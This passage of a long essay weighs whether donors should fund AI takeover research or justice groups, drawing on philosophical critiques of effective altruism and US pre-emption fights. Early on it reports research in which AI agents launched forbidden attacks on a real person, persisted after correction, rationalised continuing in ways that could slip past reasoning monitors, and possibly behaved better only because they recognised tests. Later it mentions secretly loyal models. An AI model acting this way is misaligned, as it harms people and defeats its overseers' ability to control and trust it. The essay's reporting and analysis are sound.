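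In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

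They also found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and that these always favoured continuing. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably a result of training that rewards finished tasks. If they are right, the common safeguard of monitoring an agent's reasoning could fail, because the monitor may find a plausible excuse there and raise no alarm.

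Other models behaved similarly, though mostly less often. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 further simulated exercises, and six of the eight models they tested attempted a forbidden attack at least once. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret because it usually labelled what it saw as fabricated.

These findings are good evidence that capable agents will sometimes deceive people, break rules and persist after a correction, without anyone asking them to. The findings are much weaker evidence about takeover. As far as anyone can tell, the agents did these things to finish the task they had been set. A takeover would require agents to pursue some aim for months or years, acquire money and computers, and keep going while governments and companies tried to stop them.

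The incidents should change a donor's estimate of takeover risk more if they would be surprising in a world where takeover never happens. Suppose they are three times as likely in a world heading for takeover as in one that isn't. A donor who began at 1 per cent should then move to about 3 per cent, and a sceptic who began at 0.12 per cent should move to about 0.36 per cent, so the two would still disagree.

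The incidents also don't make takeover comparable to the harms that Joy Buolamwini describes, because they matter mainly as warnings and the arrests have already harmed people. The software maintainer in AISI's test had to reject some bad code, while Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than the technology will. They reject the choice between expecting superintelligence to sweep institutions aside and keeping institutions exactly as they are. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as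 a separate species.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that capability decides everything. The critics therefore focus on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, of which alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from AI's harms, the most neglected.

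AISI's incident partly supports them. Alignment failed, and two people stopped the attack: a maintainer who reviewed the code and a member of the public who opened a suspicious file in a secure environment. More reviewers and better security would help against any AI system, including one whose makers ignored safety.

But AISI also said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Slow institutions can block changes that need their cooperation, such as replacing doctors or rewriting a tax system, better than they can stop an agent that can attack over the internet within days. An AI system would eventually need factories, power stations and people to run them, which could still obstruct a takeover. But no one knows how long these needs would hold back a system that could persuade, pay or threaten people.

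A donor who accepts this position has reason to question giving more to alignment research when that field's budget is already large, but doesn't yet have reason to give the money to a bail fund instead. Kapoor and colleagues propose research on AI progress, jobs, institutions and resilience, and they don't rank any of it against criminal justice.

### Does safety work reduce the risk?

Safety research can reduce bad behaviour in tests. Newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated exercises. Mythos 5.1 attempted the forbidden attack in 0.3 per cent of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. If safety work caused the improvement, this is about as clear a success as the field could hope for.

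AISI could not tell whether it had. The newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves better in tests may be safer or may just have learned to recognise them.

Even a real improvement in tests may not lower the chance of takeover. To do so, it has to last outside tests, carry over to more capable successors, reach companies that didn't pay for the research, and affect the kind of failure that could lead to takeover. Researchers have evidence about the first of these requirements and very little about the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among the subjects that still need research.

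Timnit Gebru argues that safety money made the danger worse by helping to found the companies that now race each other. The basic facts support her. Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI safely, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, which Dustin Moskovitz joined, and Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses invested about $500 million the next year. A company that safety-minded donors had helped to start made the model that behaved worst in AISI's tests.

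Safety research has also helped make AI products more useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by fear of losing control of AI, developed a method of training models on human ratings of their answers. OpenAI later used it to turn an erratic text generator into ChatGPT, whose success attracted much of the investment that followed.

None of this shows how much later the race would have begun without them. Google bought DeepMind, already a leading AI laboratory, in 2014 and published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Other companies had the money and the motive to build on it. OpenAI plausibly brought the race forward, perhaps by a few years, but there is no way to test this. Anthropic's defenders would add that a cautious company at the frontier can study dangerous models and share them with bodies such as AISI, which is how the public learned about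 Mythos 5.

A small chance of doing harm can cancel the expected benefit of safety spending. Suppose $1 billion lowers takeover risk by 1 in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, but also has a 1 per cent chance of speeding up the AI race enough to raise the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The expected increase in risk is also 1 in 100,000, so the spending has no net expected effect on takeover risk.

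Most of today's grants probably carry less risk of speeding up AI development than the early investments did. AI companies can now raise far more from ordinary investors than from anyone worried about safety, so a grant to an outside research group does little to keep those companies in business. The risk also depends on the work being funded. Paying independent testers to study a finished model is unlikely to make the next one more capable, but research that makes agents more obedient and reliable may also make them easier to sell.

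## Does justice require the shift whatever the numbers say?

A debtor can't refuse to repay her neighbour because a malaria charity would do more good with the money. According to the justice argument, people harmed by policing, surveillance and biased automated decisions have a similar claim on money that now goes to takeover research. If they do, a donor can't refuse them because takeover research is estimated to save more lives, even if the estimate is good. Some critics also deny that such estimates can rank causes at all.

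### Crary's case against ranking causes

Most people who make the institutional critique accept that donors should compare results, but complain that charity evaluators count only the quick and simple ones. Crary gives an example from animal charity in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021). Eight of the organisations that Animal Charity Evaluators rated most highly for 2019 worked on farmed animals. Six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only two focused more on changing the food system. The evaluator said it was more confident in its estimates of short-term gains than in those of long-term change.

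Effective altruists have replied that they can correct this bias by drawing on history and social science as well as trials. Crary thinks the fault lies deeper. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can understand an injustice such as racist policing without knowing its history and taking seriously how its victims experience it. To people at the top, institutions can seem to treat everyone equally when they don't.
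2. Effective altruists try to judge all causes from a detached position, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe".
3. This position cuts them off from what they would need to recognise structural injustice, or to judge the movements that fight it.
4. Their rankings of causes therefore have no authority, and better data would not help.

She also rejects the idea of doing the "most good". Following the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot, she treats helping people as one aim within morality, alongside others such as giving people what they are owed. On this view, a judge who awards damages to a wrongly jailed man does not produce a morally worse result than one who sends the money to a hospital. Similarly, a donor who pays a debt of justice gives up no greater good, because there is no overall total of good to reduce.

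The bail scores from Broward County are a good test of Crary's first step. A given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, so an analyst who looked only at the figures might call the tool fair. Someone who knew how heavily police patrolled certain streets would ask whether the records measured crime or policing. That person understands the scores better, but the analyst can learn the same fact and use it. Crary replies that social facts can't be described in neutral terms, so seeing them properly takes moral sensitivity as well as information. She may be right, but a grantmaker who acquired that sensitivity, perhaps by working with defendants for years, would still have to divide a budget between them and everyone else.

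Amia Srinivasan had already objected to the detached viewpoint in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015). She was criticizing a book in which William MacAskill described meeting patients at a hospital in Ethiopia and then deciding not to donate to its main charitable backer. He thought it arbitrary that he had met these women rather than others he could help for less money. Srinivasan answered that chance meetings can create obligations. She argued that people should comfort a grieving friend because she is their friend, not because they have already done enough good elsewhere.

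Her argument gives someone in Oakland a reason to support a local group after police wrongly arrest a neighbour. It gives much less guidance to a foundation that has no ties to most of the places it could fund. Srinivasan also doubted that calculation adds much once a problem becomes political, since nobody needs a model to know that "the American prison system needs fixing". That seems true, but a funder still has to work out how much to spend on fixing prisons.

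In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016), Jeff McMahan replies to critics who say that impartial morality asks people to give up their own projects and attachments. He argues that if these can excuse someone from saving a stranger, they should also excuse her from the duty not to kill one when killing matters just as much to her projects. Crary thinks this misses the point, because her objection is that the detached view hides what matters, whether or not it also demands too much.

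### Equality, need and rights

A less radical critic can keep the calculations but argue that they are incomplete. In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017), Iason Gabriel considers the movement worth supporting but thinks its usual approach gives no independent weight to equality, the needs of the worst-off, or rights, and he gives a case for each.

| Case | Choice with the larger gain in welfare | Choice that justice may favour |
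|---|---|---|
| Two villages that never interact | All the money goes to one village | Each gets half, for slightly less benefit overall |
| Extreme poverty | Help literate men in cities, who are easier to lift out of poverty | Help illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside |
| Dangerous factories | Leave them alone, because they provide jobs | Campaign for safety laws that would cost some jobs |

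The factory case most resembles the dispute over policing. Gabriel defines a right as a claim that is not easily outweighed by the sum of other people's interests, so a thousand workers' wages may not justify another worker's death. By the same reasoning, solving more murders may not justify jailing innocent people on weak face-recognition matches.

A right against wrongful arrest mainly limits what the police may do, so a donor who funds takeover research generally does not violate it. Gabriel suggests that effective altruists carry out a "rights audit" of what they recommend. Most takeover research would pass, unless it sped up the development of dangerous systems.

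He also suggests using equality and the needs of the worst-off as tie-breakers when estimates of benefit are inconclusive. These tie-breakers could decide most choices involving takeover research, because nobody can measure what the research achieves. But they would rarely favour American justice groups, since people in extreme poverty abroad are usually worse off.

Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Effective altruism*, object that Gabriel criticises little more than utilitarianism applied to global health and backed by randomised trials, and that the movement is much broader in its ethics, causes and methods. Takeover research is an example of the broader methods, since no trial could test whether it prevents a takeover. But a broader movement still has to decide how much a violated right counts against a small reduction in risk.

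### What Berkey and Chappell reply

In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Berkey (2017) argues that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. If the evidence favours institutional reform, effective altruists should fund it, as Open Philanthropy did when it paid for criminal justice campaigns. Berkey adds that effective altruists already accept a low chance of success in work on existential risk, so they should be open to reforms that are also unlikely to succeed. Critics who would accept a low chance of success for such reforms, but not for preventing extinction, need to explain the difference.

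The complaint about measurement is weak when applied to AI takeover research. A bias towards countable results might explain why a donor prefers bednets to a campaign against cash bail, but it can't explain why she prefers takeover research, whose results are harder to count than those of either.

Chappell (2023) argues in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* that if the critics' evidence suggests systemic change is a better bet than safer alternatives, effective altruists should support it, and that otherwise the critics have no basis for preferring it. He also asks why nobody could estimate the harms of racism when effective altruists are willing to estimate the harm of human extinction.

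Crary could answer that nobody can sensibly estimate either. She would also reject the dilemma because it treats a movement as a bet on an outcome. She thinks movements change the standards by which people judge outcomes, as the abolition of slavery changed what most people were willing to count as a harm. Even if she is right, critics who want the money moved still need a positive reason to move it.

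One argument that justice requires the shift is that a society has a collective duty to reform its institutions, and each member must do her part. Berkey uses a case about drowning children to argue that people don't generally have more reason to join a collective effort than to help someone in need, regardless of what everyone else can be expected to do. McMahan likewise says that individuals have to decide what to do given how others will actually behave. He compares the critics to people who condemn a doctor for treating the victims of a war instead of working to remove its causes. McMahan thinks some people should treat the wounded and others should work on the causes, which supports funding both kinds of work but doesn't show how to divide the money.

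McMahan takes much more seriously the criticism from economists that foreign charities can undermine governments that might have done more, and can help dictators stay in power by making poverty bearable. Justice groups could have the same problem at home. For example, a bail fund that frees enough defendants may reduce the pressure on a county to abolish cash bail.

Gabriel offers a practical reason to stay with a cause even when the figures favour another. Abolitionists and civil rights campaigners persisted for years, which brought them expertise, public trust and openings that a newcomer would have missed. A donor who moves on whenever another cause looks better loses those advantages. Broi makes a related critique in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (2019). As Chappell summarises it, effective altruists overlook causes where each extra dollar does more good than the one before.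 A campaign that needs $5 million to win, for instance, may achieve nothing until it gets the last million. Chappell sees this as disagreement about particular cases rather than bias, and expects large funders to pay for such a campaign if someone shows them good evidence. Both arguments are about how to get results, so they support the comparison claim more than the justice claim.

### People wronged now and people who may never exist

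If police jail a man because of a false match, he can complain about what they did to him. If humanity dies out in 2100, the people who would have lived in 2200 will never exist, so they can't complain of anything. On this view, the trillions of possible people in longtermist calculations have no claims of justice, and a donor who owes something to the jailed man can't weigh them against his claim.

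The argument applies only to people whom a catastrophe would prevent from existing, not to everyone born later. A company that buries toxic waste wrongs a child who drinks from the poisoned well in 2100, even though she is not alive when the company buries it. People born under the rule of an AI system could have a similar complaint against those who let it take over.

Chappell defends a middle position on which people have strong reasons to care about those who already exist and weaker reasons to bring good lives into being. When enough lives are at stake, the weaker reasons can add up to a great deal. If a possible life had only a thousandth of the weight of an existing one, Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figure of 100 trillion future people would still weigh as much as 100 billion people alive today. A critic has to say that debts of justice come first however large the number is.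 That is easy to accept when the debt is a $1,000 loan, but much harder if repaying it would let humanity die out.

Robert Williams and other people alive now could also be victims of an AI takeover. If a takeover killed only some people, those with little money or political influence would probably be least able to protect themselves. They have a claim to protection from a takeover as well as a claim against the police.

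The strength of that claim depends on whether small risks to different people should be added together. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers each person's chance of dying in a takeover by about 1 in 100,000. For someone with 40 healthy years left, that is an expected gain of about three and a half hours of life. Christopher Gatlin lost 17 months, so if we compare people one at a time, his claim is far stronger than anyone's claim to the safety work. Takeover research comes out ahead only if a donor adds up billions of small claims.

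Refusing to add these claims together is hard to accept, because a city could then never buy a vaccine that slightly protected each resident while one person had a larger unmet claim. And if the takeover happened, each victim would lose the whole 40 years. So the difference in size between claims is a reason to give Gatlin's extra weight, but not a convincing reason to ignore everyone else's.

Berkey points out that institutional reform has a similar problem, because it takes time and so often helps different people from those who are suffering now. He concludes that respect for today's poor can't require it. The same applies to an ordinance that makes police disclose their surveillance equipment, which may spare someone a wrongful arrest next year but does nothing for a person already in jail. A critic who relies on the claims of present victims should therefore favour compensation, legal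 defence and bail over long campaigns. Williams's lawsuit was unusual because it produced both a payment to him and rules to protect other people.

Claims based on older wrongs face a further puzzle, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Without the slave trade, different people would have met and had different children. The descendants of enslaved people would not exist, so it is unclear how the slave trade made them worse off. In an interview with Phenomenal World, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò calls this a "jarring question" and says that philosophers have treated it as a substantial obstacle to reparations. The problem does not affect claims by Williams over his arrest, or by anyone else whom an automated system has harmed in their own lifetime, because these people already existed when they were harmed.

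### What do AI companies owe?

People who cause harm owe repair to their victims, and AI companies seldom provide it. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of how organisations respond when AI systems hurt people, found that remedies and reforms were much rarer than other responses. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* says that anti-racist and Indigenous movements are protesting partly against the absence of reparations, and that no one can grasp this absence through a detached method.

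If a founder with $1 billion ran the company that supplied the face-recognition software behind all fourteen wrongful arrests on the ACLU's list, she would owe the victims $4.2 million at $300,000 each, the amount Detroit paid Williams. Most deserve more if they were held longer than his thirty hours, but even at $5 million each the total would be $70 million. She should pay it before she gives anything away, and she would have $930 million left. This fits what Chappell calls a conciliatory view, in which people first meet their special obligations and then try to do as much good as they can.

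The bill could be much larger if the list misses many victims, and people in heavily watched neighbourhoods may deserve compensation for the surveillance itself. But the police who ignored the software's limits are also to blame and should pay part of the bill.

If the founder's company makes chatbots instead, those fourteen people have no special claim on her. The people who do are those her products or operations have harmed, such as users who followed a chatbot's dangerous advice or residents whose water or power supply suffered because of a data centre. Common Dreams' *The AI Industry Must Take Responsibility for the Communities It’s Destroying* calls for a more honest accounting of the industry's environmental harm. A gift to a bail fund would not settle what she owes the people she has harmed, because the money would go to others.

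A donor who made her money from supermarkets owes no repair for AI's harms, but the field's main donors are harder to classify. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, for example, became known for work outside AI but later invested in Anthropic. People disagree about whether someone who profits from a harm without causing it owes the victims anything. If so, the amount should depend on the profit and the harm, not on how much the donor gives to takeover research.

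Crary (2024), in *Open to Debate*, also accuses longtermists of funding AI safety "to protect against their funders' own AI systems". If she is right about where the danger comes from, much of this spending is something the donors owe to the people they endanger, rather than charity, just as a chemical company owes it to its neighbours to stop its own plant exploding.

That duty exists alongside the duty of repair. A surgeon who injures a patient with dirty instruments owes that patient compensation and the next patient clean instruments, and he can't neglect one duty to meet the other. Likewise, an AI company that exposes everyone to a risk of takeover should compensate past victims out of its profits, not its safety budget. Donors with no stake in AI have more freedom. They could reasonably say that the companies should pay for research on takeover risk themselves, and spend their own money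 on something else.

### Who should decide where AI wealth goes?

Gabriel notes that politicians have to justify their policies and answer to voters, while foundations usually act on their donors' own view of the world. Gifts to civil rights groups also depend on donors who don't answer to voters. Giving Compass describes how the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, funded by Facebook wealth, withdrew from social justice, climate change and its earlier work on schools, and now puts much of its effort into technology and biomedical research.

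A large transfer could make the problem worse. Members' dues and small gifts give many civil liberties groups some independence from the rich. If a few AI donors doubled such a group's income, they would supply half of it, and the group might hesitate to sue a company whose shares those donors held.

*Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms Of Effective Altruism*, a point-by-point reply to Crary's 2024 remarks, objects that by her standard it would be undemocratic for Jeff Bezos to buy a warehouse, since nobody voted for it. It adds that people saved by bednets would vote for them. Both points have some force, but they apply better to gifts of goods and services than to gifts that shape the law. A fellowship that places an adviser in a senator's office influences rules that bind everyone, while a study of why language models deceive their users doesn't. Donors who pay for lobbying on police surveillance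 are also trying to shape the law, so any limit on political giving should apply to them too.

Tax relief gives the public a more specific claim. If the founder's $1 billion gift saved her $300 million in tax, other taxpayers would in effect have paid for 30 per cent of it. They could fairly ask for a say in how that share is spent, or for the tax to be paid instead.

Chappell answers that people can work for a more equal economy and, until they get one, still prefer that billionaires spend their money well. If private giving did more harm than good, he says, billionaires should donate to the US Treasury, and he doubts many critics believe they should. He also considers an argument that the owners of illegitimate fortunes have no right to choose where the money goes. If so, he thinks, they might be obliged to give in the best way possible, which would often mean giving to global health.

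A founder who took the objection to donor power seriously could let other people decide where her money goes. Gabriel describes a village that needs clean water, where contractors would build a better system than the residents could. He thinks the residents' own system may still be worth more, because they chose it, learned from building it and will look after it. The founder could similarly promise to divide her money however a randomly selected panel of citizens decides.

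Nobody knows whether such a panel would favour justice groups. The reply to Crary cites a poll in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Those voters did not have to give anything up to agree, and they might choose differently if they had a real budget to allocate and some time to hear from people like Williams. But a critic who wants the public to decide has to accept that the public might choose to fund takeover research.

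### American defendants or the global poor?

If justice gives priority to the worst off, it doesn't favor giving to most groups in rich countries. An American defendant awaiting trial may be in serious trouble, but a child in a malarial region may die for lack of a bednet that costs a few dollars. Chappell says it would be "indecent—unjust, even" to neglect the greater plight of the global poor, whatever people owe their own communities.

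The global poor also have claims to redress. Gabriel cites estimates that trade protection costs people in the poorest countries about $100 billion a year, and that illicit financial flows cost them another $25 billion. Voters and companies in rich countries bear some responsibility for both. A funder who wanted to remedy the largest injustices might therefore campaign for fairer trade before paying for bail or bednets.

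The case for funding local justice groups is stronger when the donor has a special tie to the injustice. Chappell compares such ties to parents' obligations to their children. Detroit's residents pay their police and elect the officials who oversee them, so they have a stronger duty to Williams than to someone jailed by police in another country. Americans in general share that duty to a lesser degree, through the federal and state laws that govern policing. Tallinn is Estonian, so he does not share it as a citizen and would need another connection, such as an investment in the company that sold the software.

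## Can the same work serve both ends?

People who work on takeover risk often reply that donors face a false choice, because the same work can reduce present harms and prevent a catastrophe. Some work does both, such as passing a law to protect employees who report dangers. The law would cover an engineer who finds that her company's hiring software rejects Black applicants, and a colleague who finds that the company's newest model has escaped its test environment. But a bail fund and a study of deceptive models have much less in common. The more of the budget that pays for work both sides want, the more this reply helps in deciding how to spend it.

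### Common causes

Brauner and Chan, who helped to organise the 2023 extinction statement, defended it that year in a TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that today's harms and the risk of extinction have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what people intend. For example, a health system meant to give care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm used past spending to estimate need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm gave those patients less care. The other cause is competition without much accountability. To save money, the Dutch tax authority relied on AI risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty.

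Brauner and Chan proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and a shift in AI spending from making systems smarter to making them safer and studying their social effects. Under the last proposal, civil rights work and takeover research would both gain money that would otherwise go to faster AI development, so neither would lose money to the other. But a foundation doesn't control a technology company's research budget, so it would still have to decide how to divide its own between the two.

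Two problems with a common cause can also need different solutions. The health system could correct its algorithm by choosing a better measure of need, but that wouldn't help expose a model that hides its aims. Robert Williams's arrest doesn't fit the first cause. Detroit's software listed similar-looking faces, as it was supposed to, and detectives then built a misleading line-up around one of them. Research on making AI do what people intend would not have kept him out of jail, but stricter rules for the police might have. The argument from common causes therefore gives a donor more reason to fund accountability than technical safety research.

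### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) suggests a closer connection: present harms could themselves build up to an existential catastrophe. In this "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with a "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden disaster caused by a superintelligent system.

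She imagines the world in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggling at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

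One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That connectedness makes a global crisis more plausible, but doesn't show that it would be permanent. She gives no probability for the scenario, and acknowledges that many social harms pose no existential risk.

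Kasirzadeh wants researchers to pay as much attention to how social harms compound as to how a superintelligent system might fail. She also recommends that separate bodies monitor each part of society and share what they find, while a central authority oversees the most advanced AI. A donor who accepted her argument would fund this research and monitoring, and perhaps better protection for power grids. The donor would have less reason to give to a bail fund, since ending every false arrest in America would not stop the cyberattack in the story.

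Loi, Müller and Spielkamp make a similar argument in AlgorithmWatch's 2025 position paper. They describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and humanity can't deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as an AI system with the wrong goals, and complain that longtermists give it far less attention. If each of the three later steps had a one in five chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three would be 1 in 125. That is high enough to matter, but the one in five is invented, and nobody has measured how much a grant to a civil liberties group would lower the risk, so a critic who rejects takeover research as too speculative can't consistently rely on this chain.

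AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating human-level AI as the only priority. Loi and colleagues accept that accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other. They think cooperation breaks down when longtermists multiply a small probability by a nearly infinite number of future people, because no present harm can match the result. This fairly describes the purest longtermist reasoning, but it describes less well the funders who keep separate budgets for people alive today, or those who fear takeover mainly because it could kill people living now.

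### Policies with two uses

Most of the policies that both sides support are rules for companies and governments. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, found that the two sides support many of the same proposals and both believe that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously. The table shows how five kinds of rule could serve both sides, and what each might miss.

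| Policy | Use against takeover | Use against present harms | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Test whether a model deceives people or evades control | Test whether a tool disadvantages a racial group | Tests of a model don't show how an employer or police force uses it |
| Liability | Make companies pay when their AI agents attack others | Let victims of discrimination sue | Nobody could collect damages after a takeover |
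| Incident reporting | Alert regulators when a model escapes a test | Alert regulators to false arrests or wrongly stopped benefits | A high threshold excludes harm to one person |
| Whistleblower protection | Let laboratory staff report hidden dangers | Let staff report known bias | A law for AI developers may not cover police or landlords |
| Limits on use | Keep AI from controlling weapons on its own | Restrict surveillance and automated decisions about benefits | Limits on police don't restrain an AI laboratory |

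The details of each rule determine whom it helps. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would have made the largest developers publish plans for handling catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Michigan's software, which wrongly accused about 20,000 people of unemployment fraud, would probably have fallen below that threshold, as would a false arrest. An incident-reporting law with the same definition would therefore do almost nothing for defendants, though it would help takeover researchers a lot.

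In a July 2026 letter to a commission of House Democrats, The Leadership Conference (2026), a coalition of more than 240 civil rights organisations, and its co-signers asked Congress to write "disparate impact" liability into law. This lets people sue over a practice that disadvantages a protected group without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. The signatories argued that requiring victims to prove intent would give companies a reason to stay ignorant of their systems' faults. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that hacks a company without instructions, since its developer didn't intend the hack either. But lawsuits deter disasters poorly when the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

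Human oversight also requires more than having people involved. Detectives and a security contractor took part in Williams's arrest, and none of them caught the mistake. The useful part of the Detroit settlement was its requirement for independent evidence before a line-up. An AI laboratory could similarly require a second, separate check before an agent takes a dangerous action.

### Seizures of power by people

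Civil liberties work may be most valuable to longtermists as protection against people who use AI to seize power. An AI-enabled coup of this kind differs from an AI takeover because the AI systems obey a president, general or company executive instead of pursuing their own goals.

People who want to rule by force have always needed help from many others. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak orders or resign. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent. Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought examined this danger in 2025, including the possibility of someone at an AI company secretly making its models loyal to himself.

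Civil liberties groups already oppose some of what such a leader would need. A government could use Flock's network of license plate cameras to hunt its opponents, and that network shrinks whenever a town switches its cameras off. Warrants, public records laws and independent courts also make it harder to act in secret. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which surveillance provokes resistance, governments respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.

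These protections do much less against a takeover by AI. A court that can jail a police chief for ignoring its orders can't punish an AI system that has copied itself to computers around the world. Technical safety research has the opposite weakness, because a perfectly obedient AI system would be no threat to its owner but would also obey a dictator. Research on detecting hidden instructions in a model could help with both dangers, because the instructions might come from a plotter or from a fault in training.

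Loi and colleagues note that the longtermists William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracies among the major challenges that advanced AI could bring. A civil liberties group that fights government surveillance could therefore ask a longtermist donor for money on the grounds that its work helps prevent such autocracies. A tenants' group or a bail fund would find that argument harder to make, and the donor might also prefer groups that work on armies and AI companies to those that work on city police.

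### The campaign to save state laws

The two sides have cooperated most visibly against federal pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws. The Leadership Conference and more than 50 other groups urged the Senate to remove the ban. A joint letter that month (NCLC, 2025) warned of both the industry's unpredictable safety risks and the loss of civil rights protections. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

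Republicans tried again that autumn, but Congress left similar language out of its annual defence bill in December. Days later President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no power to eliminate state laws.

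The draft Great American AI Act revived the idea in June 2026. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use. More than 130 signatories opposed it in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). Most were labour, consumer, children's and civil rights groups. The signatories included the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, and Secure Justice, the small Oakland group that counts towns' Flock cancellations.

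The signatories explained why they had a common interest. They argued that training is the only way to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon or from refusing loans because of an applicant's race. Companies could therefore call almost any rule about a model's behaviour a rule about its development, and ask a court to throw it out. Even if the companies would eventually lose, a state attorney general with a small budget might give up before the case was over. The ACLU also warned that the draft could block privacy, antidiscrimination and AI safety laws.

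AI safety groups had something to gain from the draft, which included federal safety rules for the largest developers. These would replace the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but still opposed overriding state laws, partly because they did more for child safety and consumers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another AI safety group, ran advertisements against the ban in the home state of Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two lead authors.

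Safety groups also have a tactical reason to work with campaigners on everyday harms. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least.

### Where the alliance divided

The groups agreed more about who should be allowed to make rules than about what the rules should require. The Leadership Conference's July 2026 letter, which had 30 signatories, called for bias audits, privacy protection, disparate impact liability and help for displaced workers, but didn't mention catastrophic risk. In September, 20 organisations asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced AI, in a letter published by ARI (2026). They warned of catastrophic and possibly existential risks,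 and didn't mention discrimination.

Both letters opposed weakening state laws, but only ARI, Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action signed both. The Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statements started the public dispute, signed the September letter alongside Common Cause and Consumer Reports. The ACLU, EPIC and the Leadership Conference did not sign it. They may have disagreed with it, or the organisers may never have asked them.

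The bill's sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but leave alone state laws on the people and companies that use AI. The bill therefore threatens takeover work more directly than it threatens most civil rights laws, although a court that read "developer" broadly could put more of those laws at risk.

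The Alliance for a Better Future, an advocacy group that Capitol Releases quotes, called the bill one of the strongest attempts yet at a federal framework. In ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, ARI president Brad Carson welcomed some of the changes but still objected to the pre-emption clause. ARI also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

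On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor" pre-emption, which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The September signatories had asked for much the same thing. The proposal will have a better chance in the House once Democrats take control in January 2027, but somebody would still have to decide which state laws are more protective.

Nobody can say how much the alliance contributed to these results. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed the 2025 ban, and they probably had more influence on Republican senators than the Leadership Conference did. The groups also had a setback in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

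### What civil liberties groups object to

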